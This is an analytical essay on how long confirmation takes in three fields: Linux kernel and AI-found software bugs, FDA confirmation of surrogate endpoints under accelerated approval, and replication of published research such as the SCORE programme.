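| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 | 11,090 |

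A bug introduced in 2022 is on the list only if someone fixed it by January 2026, so no lifetime in that row can exceed four years. A bug that nobody has found yet has no record, so this is strictly right truncation, although Qu describes it as right censoring.

The figure for 2010 is 0% because Qu's program searches only for the tag's current form, which came into use later. Corbet traces that form to October 2013, and LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* counts no such tags in any version up to 3.11, two in 3.12 and 2,112 in 6.0. Any 2010 bug fixed within a year was fixed by the end of 2011, almost two years before the first tag, so the program could not detect the fix. The 9.9-year mean is also inflated, because a 2010 bug had to survive at least 2.8 years to be listed.

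The table isn't enough to show that the rise from 0% to 69% is real progress, though Qu treats it that way. Developers adopted the tag gradually. Version 3.18, at the end of 2014, had 209 tags, and version 4.20, four years later, had 1,208. Even then, Smackerel of Opinion (2019) found it on only about one commit in eight, so many quick fixes from 2014 and 2015 must be missing. Truncation affects the later rows, because bugs from mid-2018 had seven and a half years to turn up and those from mid-2022 had only three and a half. If 15% of the recorded 2018 bugs took longer than three and a half years, leaving them out would raise that year's 54% to 64%, and most of the improvement since 2018 would disappear.

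### A defect settles the question, but a clean search does not

One defect is enough to prove that a program is faulty, and the proof often takes only seconds. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers sent 112 bugs found by an AI model to the makers of Firefox, and all of them turned out to be real. The bugs were memory errors, which an automatic tool can confirm by running the program.

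Passing tests does not prove that a program has no defects. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10²² years. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the program meets its written specification, which may itself contain mistakes.

Without a proof, the claim "this code is sound" can be settled only by finding a defect, which shows that it is false. Suppose a reviewer declares 100 programs sound, and users find defects in 30 of them over the next ten years. All 30 settled verdicts are wrong, however good the reviewer was, because the correct verdicts stay unsettled.

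The recent history of curl shows that a search can find few vulnerabilities while many remain. In May 2026 Stenberg announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found one vulnerability in curl. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in June the project fixed 18 more, found by the security company Aisle and others. One of them was 25 years old. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced another 22 for October. Stenberg writes that on 5 November an Anthropic scanner reported 45 more possible vulnerabilities, rating one as medium severity and 44 as low.

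### Estimating what nobody has found

Some undiscovered defects will eventually be found, and older software gives a rough idea of how many. In December 2022, LWN's table listed 242 known bugs introduced in version 6.0 of the Linux kernel, which was two months old, and 1,308 introduced in version 5.8, from 2020. Jonathan Corbet sees the counts for older versions levelling out at 1,200 to 1,400. If version 6.0 has as many bugs, developers had found about a fifth of them by then. This estimate assumes that new code is about as buggy as old code and that people search it equally hard.

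The total number of fixes may never level off. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) analyses fixes to 53 kernel versions and finds that 58% of post-release fixes come more than 200 days after release. From then on, the running total grows roughly as the cube root of time, which has no upper limit. Between years 5 and 10, this curve raises the total by 27%, and the exponential curve of Alexopoulos and colleagues raises it by 30%. Between years 10 and 20, the increases are 27% and 9%. The tagged record covers about 12 years, which is too short to show which curve is right.

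Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the number of defects in a program from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one team finds 60 defects, another finds 50, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's defects. If it also found a quarter of all the defects, there are 200. Together the teams found 95 different defects, so 105 remain hidden.

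For this to work, nobody may add or remove defects between the searches, and the teams must recognise when two reports describe the same defect. The searches must also be independent, which AI tools make doubtful. Willy Tarreau, who handles kernel security reports and is quoted by Willison (2026), says that reports have risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that bugs found by two different people now turn up daily, which never used to happen. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel developer, sees different groups report the same flaw within days. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, blames "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, though the overlap could also mean that few flaws are left. If shared tools raised the overlap in the example from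 15 to 30, the estimate of remaining defects would drop from 105 to 20, with no change in the program. Splitting up the work has the opposite effect. Carlini and colleagues point each AI agent at a different file to avoid duplicates, so comparing two agents' lists would greatly overestimate the total.

The method also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy defects, of which each team finds half, and 100 that neither team can detect. The expected overlap is 25, so the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100, which leaves out all the hard defects.

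Testers can also plant defects to estimate how many real ones remain. If they find 40 of 50 planted defects and 80 real ones, they have presumably found 80% of the real ones too, which leaves 20. This works only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones.

Other models extrapolate from a falling rate of discovery, but Alexopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that the rate often doesn't fall, and that when it does, people may simply be searching less. In July 2026 curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports and received almost none, so that month's count isn't evidence of how many vulnerabilities remained in the code. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) finds no sign yet of a decline in curl's bug fixes.

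### Search effort and the discoveries of 2026

The same defect can stay hidden for a week or for decades, depending on who looks for it and how. Qu describes a kernel bug that lasted from August 2006 to August 2025, although running one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes would have exposed it. Bugs in the kernel's drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars and factories, last 4.2 years on average, and graphics bugs last 1.4 years. Qu attributes the difference to how thoroughly people test each part.

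In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, turned up this flaw and several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that people had tested heavily for years. The underlying mistake is 23 years old, dating from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010. Because such searches are now cheap, past lifetimes are a poor guide to how long the remaining flaws will last.

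Better searching can make the average lifetime longer for a while, because it finds old defects that earlier searches missed. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs, to make lifetimes rise sharply and then fall. They saw neither change among the kernel's memory flaws, perhaps because new fuzzing techniques kept finding more old bugs.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 they stood as follows.

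| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes the most severe findings, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. Of the reported findings, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the number reported had fallen since October, mainly because many findings turned out to be duplicates.

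That leaves 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch. Many of the reports are recent, so the 12% patched so far is not the share that maintainers will eventually patch. But patches have been slow even for the older reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched on 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have been unpatched after more than five months, ignoring later corrections for duplicates.

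Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to the human work of checking, reporting and patching them. Defect lifetimes measured up to the fix will therefore include more and more time when people already knew about the defect, so future studies will also need the date of discovery.

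## How often, and how late, are surrogate endpoints in medicine confirmed?

A trial that tests whether a cancer drug extends life has to run until enough patients have died, which can take years. Scans can show within months whether the drug shrinks tumours. Drug companies therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier result that stands in for how patients feel, how they function or how long they live. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* describes the two most common surrogates for cancer drugs. Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%. Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies.

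Response rate is also easy to measure, because tumours rarely shrink on their own and so a trial doesn't need a comparison group. Survival times vary widely with or without treatment, so showing that a drug extends life usually requires a comparison group that doesn't receive it.

### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if testing a treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the outcome. Researchers usually check this with four conditions:

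1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are related.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

In symbols, the fourth condition is P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate). If this condition fails, a surrogate can predict survival well and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a drug, as in this hypothetical example.

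| | Standard treatment | New drug, condition 4 holds | New drug with toxic side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour shrinks | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Alive after 2 years, if it shrinks | 60% | 60% | 51% |
| Alive after 2 years, if it doesn't | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Alive after 2 years, all patients | 33% | 42% | 33% |

In every column, patients whose tumours shrink are 30 percentage points more likely to be alive after two years. Both versions of the new drug shrink tumours in four times as many patients as the standard treatment does. But the toxic version's side effects kill as many patients as its tumour shrinkage saves. For this reason, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) says that a surrogate must predict how the outcome changes after treatment, and that correlation with the outcome is not enough.

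The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to show that it helped patients live longer, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues link this to more deaths from the treatment itself. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) gives the older examples of encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular heartbeats. A later trial found that patients who took these drugs were more likely to die than patients on a placebo.

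Checking the fourth condition requires data on survival, but the surrogate was meant to spare researchers the wait for those data. A surrogate that meets the conditions for one drug can also fail them for another with different side effects. Researchers therefore often compare many trials to see whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) report in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that response rate and progression-free survival are only weakly to moderately linked with survival or quality of life.

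### Accelerated approval

The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. Under the programme, the FDA approves a drug for a serious disease that lacks good treatments if a trial shows an effect on a surrogate that the FDA judges "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the FDA accepts the result as proof of benefit, it converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, the company usually withdraws the drug for that use at the FDA's request. If the company refuses, the FDA can start proceedings to withdraw the approval.

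The first trials are often small. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked at 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The main trials behind the original approvals had a median of 143 patients, 69% had no comparison group, and 84% used response rate as their main measure.

### How long confirmation takes

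Tibau and colleagues followed all 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. An indication is a specific approved use, so one drug can have several. By the end of August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to regular approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) had neither outcome. The median time was 3.10 years to conversion and 3.82 years to withdrawal.

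Both medians leave out the 34 open cases, so they are too short as a forecast for a new approval. *Verified Clinical Benefit*, the FDA's public list of conversions, shows that the agency had converted another 15 indications from the same years by mid-July 2026. Their median delay was 5.6 years, and the quickest took 3.4. Half of the 102 conversions came within 3.10 years, but those 51 make up only 31% of the 166 approvals. It took about five years for half of the 166 to convert.

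Drugs converted to regular approval after a median of 2.15 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.70 years when it didn't. A large benefit takes fewer patients and less time to detect, and a company with a good drug has more reason to hurry. Naci and colleagues found a similar gap among six breast cancer indications, which took an average of 16 months to convert or be withdrawn if they had a survival benefit and 36 months if they had none. Tibau and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients should treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign. Because drugs without a survival benefit take longer to resolve, the resolved cases also overstate how well the pending ones will turn out.

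It is less clear whether confirmation has become faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to the date of accelerated approval, truncation explains some of the fall, because a drug approved in 2022 could be counted only if its approval was converted within about two years. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 indications approved from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Over that period, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. The fall in time to withdrawal is also partly an artefact of truncation, because 9.9 years had not yet passed since the 2017 approvals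 when the study was done.

### What a conversion settles

Of the 46 indications that Liu and colleagues studied, the FDA had converted 29, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still open after a median of 6.3 years. So 85% were administratively closed, but only 20 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA must therefore have converted at least nine without such evidence.

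The difference comes mostly from what the FDA accepts as confirmation. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions of approvals granted from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on survival, 21 on progression-free survival and 7 on response rate, with or without duration of response, and it granted one despite a negative trial. So in 29 of the 48, the evidence still didn't show that patients live longer.

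The confirmatory trial may also study different patients. In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval covered a different indication from the accelerated one, often an earlier stage of treatment for the same cancer. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, an article by the American Association for Cancer Research, Cliff warns that this can leave important questions about the original patients unanswered, especially if the new trial fails.

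Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is an example from outside cancer. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 points on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, but the FDA still converted the accelerated approval to full approval for children who could walk, because of better results on some secondary measures that the trial was not designed to test.

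A withdrawal can also leave open whether the drug works. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it clears amyloid plaques from the brain. According to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), the approval ended in November 2024, after its manufacturer, Biogen, had dropped the drug and stopped the confirmatory trial that would have tested whether it works. Lecanemab, approved on the same surrogate in January 2023, received full approval six months later because its large trial had finished before the accelerated approval.

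The FDA disputes the pessimistic reading of these figures. A spokesperson quoted in BioSpace's *AACR* said that "the overwhelming majority of products have shown clinical benefit in confirmatory trials". Whether that is true depends largely on whether delayed tumour growth counts as a benefit in itself. A useful drug might also fail to show longer survival because, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out, many trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which narrows the gap in survival. So the lack of a proven benefit in Liu's study doesn't mean that a drug is useless. But delayed tumour growth doesn't show that patients live longer or feel better, and only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined had reported on quality of life when the FDA converted the approval.

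Naci and colleagues examined 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, a single set of drugs in which the two kinds of resolution are easiest to compare.

| By the end of November 2024 | Indications |
|---|---|
| **FDA decision** | |
| Converted | 51 |
| Withdrawn | 16 |
| Open | 23 |
| **Effect on survival** | |
| Longer survival shown | 27 |
| No benefit found | 30 |
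| Unknown | 33 |

The FDA has made its decision for 74% of the indications, and the effect on survival is known for 63%. For 11 of the 33 indications where that effect is unknown, the only trials had no comparison group, so waiting longer for their results won't help. Of the 51 indications that the FDA converted to regular approval, 25 had evidence of longer survival.

Outside accelerated approval, the FDA often doesn't ask for confirmation. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, examined 105 regular approvals of drugs that the FDA had singled out as promising. In 61 (58%), the main trials used only surrogates as their primary measures. The FDA required a follow-up study of effectiveness for just 4 of those 61. Not requiring one may be reasonable for well-tested surrogates, such as clearing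 a virus from the blood, but 19 of the 61 approvals were for uses that don't appear in the FDA's table of accepted surrogates.

### The value and cost of early access

Waiting for survival data also shortens lives if the drug works. Naci and colleagues estimated the benefit of getting cancer drugs before confirmation for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 patients received drugs for the 90 indications during the early-access period and gained an estimated 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022. Three of the 90 approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gain.

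Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, which is above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts often use as the limit for good value. The cost per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. About 48% of the patients took a drug for an indication with no survival benefit, and 17% took one for an indication that was later withdrawn.

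The estimate depends on what would have happened without the programme. Naci and colleagues count the whole period from accelerated approval to conversion as early access, even if the company could have finished its trial sooner. A slow confirmatory trial therefore makes the programme look better if the drug works and worse if it doesn't. When they capped the period at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost fell to about $179,000 per year of life. Their main estimate also leaves out improvements in quality of life and assumes no gain where survival data are missing. The total gain across patients of all ages is larger. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that 911,000 cancer patients had gained 263,000 years of life by 2022.

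These figures support early access for some drugs, but not long delays in testing them. Early approval of a drug that works has already delivered most of the gain by the time trial results arrive, while each further year of waiting for results on a drug that doesn't work adds costs and side effects.

### The 2022 law and its first results

Early approval can delay confirmation, because patients have less reason to join a trial once their doctor can prescribe the drug. Tibau and colleagues found that the median time to conversion to regular approval was 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial had begun before the accelerated approval and 5.59 years when it hadn't. In 2022, government inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion dates.

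In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and to set targets for recruiting patients and finishing the trial. Congress also required companies to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals. The FDA explained in draft guidance in January 2025 that a trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, shows progress towards it and has begun to enrol patients.

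The FDA seems to be using the first of these powers. *Ongoing*, the FDA's list of open cancer approvals, includes ten granted between May 2025 and May 2026. All ten require a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. For eight, the FDA tells the company to "complete" the trial, which suggests that it had already started. But the FDA does not always require a trial to have started before approval. In September 2025 it approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the US, and gave the company until early 2026 to start enrolling patients.

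The trials required for some older entries on the list will add little new information. Those for Bizengri, approved in December 2024 for rare forms of lung and pancreatic cancer, measure response rate and duration of response again in more patients. Even if the FDA converts those approvals, the trials will not show whether the drug extends life.

Some deadlines are still missed. In July 2026 the list included at least four approvals with original completion dates between September 2024 and December 2025. One of them, the lymphoma drug Columvi, missed its date even though its trial had finished. FDA advisers voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 that the results did not carry over to US patients. Only 25 of the 274 participants were from North America.

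There is little evidence on whether withdrawal has become faster. Only three companies have ever fought a withdrawal. The process took 11 months for Avastin and 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, under the old rules, and seven months for Pepaxto, a cancer drug, under the new ones. The removal of Xpovio's lymphoma indication in April 2026 was the first withdrawal of a cancer approval since 2024, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). IntuitionLabs lists another in June, for Tazverik, after the drug's confirmatory trial found more new blood cancers among treated patients. Outside cancer, the FDA let the liver drug Ocaliva stay on the market after its confirmatory trial failed in 2024, then asked the manufacturer to withdraw it in 2025, nine years after approval.

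Conversions have continued, with 14 for cancer in 2025 and 5 more by mid-July 2026. Their median delay was 5.1 years, because many were for approvals granted before the law. Five of the 19 were for approvals granted after it, and these took between 1.2 and 2.7 years. No approval granted under the new law had been open for more than about three and a half years, so slower conversions are still missing from the figures, and the shorter delays may not be an improvement.

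In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, announced a review of past accelerated approvals that would compare surrogate results with what later happened to patients, as reported in BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). Such a review could show which surrogates are reliable enough to use for the next drug, but only where someone later measured the patient outcome.

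## How many published research claims are ever tested again?

Researchers who publish an ordinary finding have no duty to test it again, unlike a company with an accelerated drug approval, which has to run a confirmatory trial. Whether anyone retests the finding depends on interest, money and access to data.

The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit organisation, distinguishes three kinds of test in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026):

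- Reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data.
- Robustness testing applies other reasonable analyses to the same data.
- Replication tests the same question on new data.

Suppose a survey of 500 people finds that those who sleep longer earn more. Rerunning the survey's calculations is a reproduction, and it may expose a coding error within a day. Repeating the calculations with an adjustment for age is a robustness test. Surveying another 500 people is a replication, the only one of the three checks that can show the first 500 were unusual.

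### How often researchers replicate a paper

Researchers measure the replication rate by taking a set of papers and searching the later literature for attempts to test them. *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* (Iqbal, Wallach and colleagues, 2016) covers a random sample of biomedical papers, and *Reproducible research practices, transparency, and open access data in the biomedical literature* covers later years. In economics, *Replications in Development Economics* (Sukhtankar) covers ten leading journals, and *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics* (Berry, Coffman and colleagues, 2017) covers one year of the *American Economic Review*. In medicine, *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) covers studies with more than 2,000 citations, and *Reproducibility of clinical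 research in critical care* covers treatments used in intensive care.

| Papers | With at least one replication |
|---|---|
| Biomedical, 2000–2014 | 8 of 259 (3%) |
| Biomedical, 2015–2017 | 2 of 97 (2%) |
| Development economics, 2000–2015 | 71 of 1,138 (6%) |
| *American Economic Review*, 2010 | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Very highly cited clinical studies, 2004–2018 | 24 of 89 (27%) |
| Intensive-care treatments | 66 (42%) |

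The estimates differ partly because the studies define replication differently. Iqbal and colleagues counted only later papers that said they were trying to replicate a finding, and none of those repeated a whole study. Berry and colleagues counted any paper whose results bear directly on whether the original is right. Sukhtankar included reanalyses of the same data, which made up most of the 71 cases. Only about 26 papers, 2.3% of the total, were tested on new samples. In medicine, da Costa and colleagues generally accepted a replication only if it had a stronger design than the original or at least as many patients, so their 27% leaves out smaller attempts.

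The rest of the variation in replication rates depends mostly on how much attention papers receive. Sukhtankar found that replicated papers had nearly four times as many citations as the others, and Berry and colleagues found a replication for every paper with more than 100 citations in published work. The economist Hamermesh found that eight of ten heavily cited papers in labour economics had at least five replications each. He argues that most other articles are essentially ignored, so it doesn't matter that nobody replicates them. That is a fair defence of how researchers spend their time, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how reliable ordinary papers are or to check their own judgments of them.

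Some surveys instead measure the share of published articles that are replications. According to *Psychology, replication & beyond*, about 1.07% of articles in leading psychology journals since 1900 are replications, and fewer than a fifth of those closely followed the original method. LSE Impact of Social Sciences (2018) gives 0.1% for the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014. In a more recent random sample, *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)* found 10 replications among 188 articles, or 5%. These percentages don't measure the share of published claims that are tested again, because several replications often test the same paper. The 52 replications that Berry and colleagues found covered only 20 papers.

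### How long a replication takes to appear

For the intensive-care treatments that were replicated, the first replication appeared an average of 4.6 years after the original study. This is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long delays than an ordinary average does. The other 58% of treatments have no replication, so the median delay for the whole set can't be calculated yet.

In the *American Economic Review* sample, the share replicated rose by about five percentage points a year and had not slowed when the count ended in 2016. The 29% therefore covers only about the first six years, and the eventual share could be much higher.

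Lists of completed replications leave out those that have not happened yet, so they understate the typical delay. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) covers 24 replications in a young field of computer science. Five appeared within a year of the original study, and the longest delay was ten years. Eight of the 24 shared an author with the original study, so they were not fully independent.

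### The SCORE programme

The largest attempt to replicate a broad sample of papers was SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. It began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports on its replications.

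The organisers drew 3,900 papers from 62 journals in the social and behavioural sciences, all published between 2009 and 2018, and identified a claim in each. They made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication. Research teams started replicating 198 of them and finished 164, which is 4% of the original sample and 11% of the eligible papers. The published results came 7 to 17 years after the original papers.

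The 1,500 eligible papers were still representative of the journals, because the organisers had used random sampling up to that point. Each paper then needed a team with the right expertise, equipment and time, and many never got one. Teams completed 139 replications from the 600 papers eligible in the programme's first phase (23%), but only 25 from the 900 in the second (3%). Both groups came from the same journals and years, so the difference probably reflects how much effort went into each phase.

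| Field | Eligible papers | Replications completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 294 | 36 (12%) | 47.2% |
| Economics | 255 | 24 (9%) | 42.5% |
| Education | 172 | 13 (8%) | 63.1% |
| Political science | 212 | 15 (7%) | 52.0% |
| Psychology | 369 | 58 (16%) | 49.0% |
| Sociology | 198 | 18 (9%) | 51.1% |
| All | 1,500 | 164 (11%) | 49.3% |

Psychology papers were about twice as likely as education or political science papers to get a completed replication. This hardly affects the overall success rate, which would be about 50% if each field counted in proportion to its eligible papers. Selection within fields is harder to correct for. A one-hour experiment is easy to repeat, but a study that followed children for ten years is not, unless someone already has similar data. Tyner and colleagues say that findings that are expensive to test again could plausibly replicate more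 often than others, less often or about as often. With no assumptions about the 1,336 eligible papers that have no completed replication, the share of all eligible papers that would replicate could be anywhere from 5% to 94%.

The sample also excludes qualitative research and claims that something has no effect, so the results don't apply to those.

### Smaller effects the second time

By the most common criterion, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. An effect is "significant" if a result at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. By this measure, 80.8 of the 164 papers (49.3%) replicated. The count is fractional because each paper counts once, even if teams tested several of its claims. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with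 an opposing pattern.

The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, so the median effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

Some of that fall would have happened even if every original researcher had worked flawlessly. The median original study had 206 participants or other observations. In a simple test of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study can get a significant result only by overestimating the correlation. SCORE selected only positive findings, so its sample included many such overestimates.

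The replications were larger, with a median sample of 545, which is enough to detect a correlation of 0.25 almost every time. Tyner and colleagues put the median chance of detecting the original effect at 99.6%. But a simple test with a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about 35% of the time, so some of the failed replications probably tested real effects that are much smaller than the original papers reported.

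### What counts as a successful replication

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for replication success, though not every criterion suited every paper, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The criteria can give different results for the same pair of studies. One example is a hypothetical pair with SCORE's median values, in which the original study has a correlation of 0.25 in a sample of 206 and the replication has a correlation of 0.10 in a sample of 545.

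| Criterion | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | p = 0.02 | Success |
| The original effect lies within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 0.25 is outside 0.02–0.18 | Failure |
| The new effect lies within the original's 95% confidence interval | 0.10 is outside 0.12–0.37 | Failure |
| The new effect lies within a 95% prediction interval, which allows for chance in both studies | 0.10 is inside 0.09–0.39 | Success |
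| The two studies combined show a significant effect | Combined correlation 0.14, p = 0.0001 | Success |

The right criterion depends on the question. Significance helps to decide whether an effect exists, but the intervals matter more for estimating its size, for example to judge whether a policy is worth its cost. Combining the original and replication studies gave the highest success rate in SCORE, 74.8%, but this method counts the original result as evidence for itself. Because SCORE chose original studies for their positive results, that rate is probably too high.

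Even a clear failure to replicate may not refute the original claim, because the setting may have changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of US political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. If the result differs, the original claim could still have been true in 2009. Longer delays make this worse because more of the setting will have changed.

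A successful replication can also mislead. In the sleep example, good health might cause people both to sleep longer and to earn more. New surveys would then keep finding the link even if sleep had no effect on earnings.

In *Is economics self-correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) surveyed replicators and original authors about replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. The two groups often did not agree on whether the original contribution still stood. Other economists rarely cited the comments and kept citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found substantive problems.

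Many researchers don't know whether a replication exists. Berry and colleagues asked researchers who had cited the 2010 papers how many published replications there were. On a scale from 0 to 100, these researchers' average confidence in their answers was 35. The Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* describes a database meant to fix this, with more than 2,100 pairs of original studies and replications.

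### Testing the same data again

Reproduction and robustness tests don't require collecting new data, but they do need the original data. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE found data for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. The shortage is worse in some other fields. None of the 268 biomedical papers that Iqbal and colleagues checked gave access to all its raw data. If the only copy of a dataset disappears, nobody can reproduce the analysis, although a replication may still be possible.

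SCORE researchers tried to reproduce 143 papers. They got approximately the same result for 74% and precisely the same for 54%. With the original data and code, the rates were 91% and 77%. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, the rates fell to 38% and 11%.

To test robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 papers, choosing their own methods. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less often, with only 34% of the reanalyses coming within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Many findings are therefore uncertain even before anyone tests them on other people.

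### Predicting the result instead

If most claims will never be replicated, good predictions of the results would be useful. SCORE tested two ways of collecting predictions from people. In repliCATS, small groups held structured discussions of each claim. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts whose value depended on whether the claim replicated. On the measure most favorable to each method, repliCATS was right about 76% of the time and the markets about 78%. If half of the claims replicate, always giving the same answer would be right about half the time. Accuracy can be measured only on claims with a completed replication, so rewarding forecasters for predictions about the others requires different scoring methods.

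The results are close to those of earlier projects. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 findings and found that prediction markets were correct for 73% of them and surveys for 66%. Both were too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Market predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. Of the 31 findings predicted to fail, 28 did, while about a third of those predicted to succeed also failed.

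None of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective. SCORE began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about what current AI models can do. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading programs on 402 past replications and let people trade alongside them on 30 SCORE claims whose results were still unpublished. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat program-only markets, except in marketing and education. With five claims per field, one surprising result could reverse any of those comparisons.

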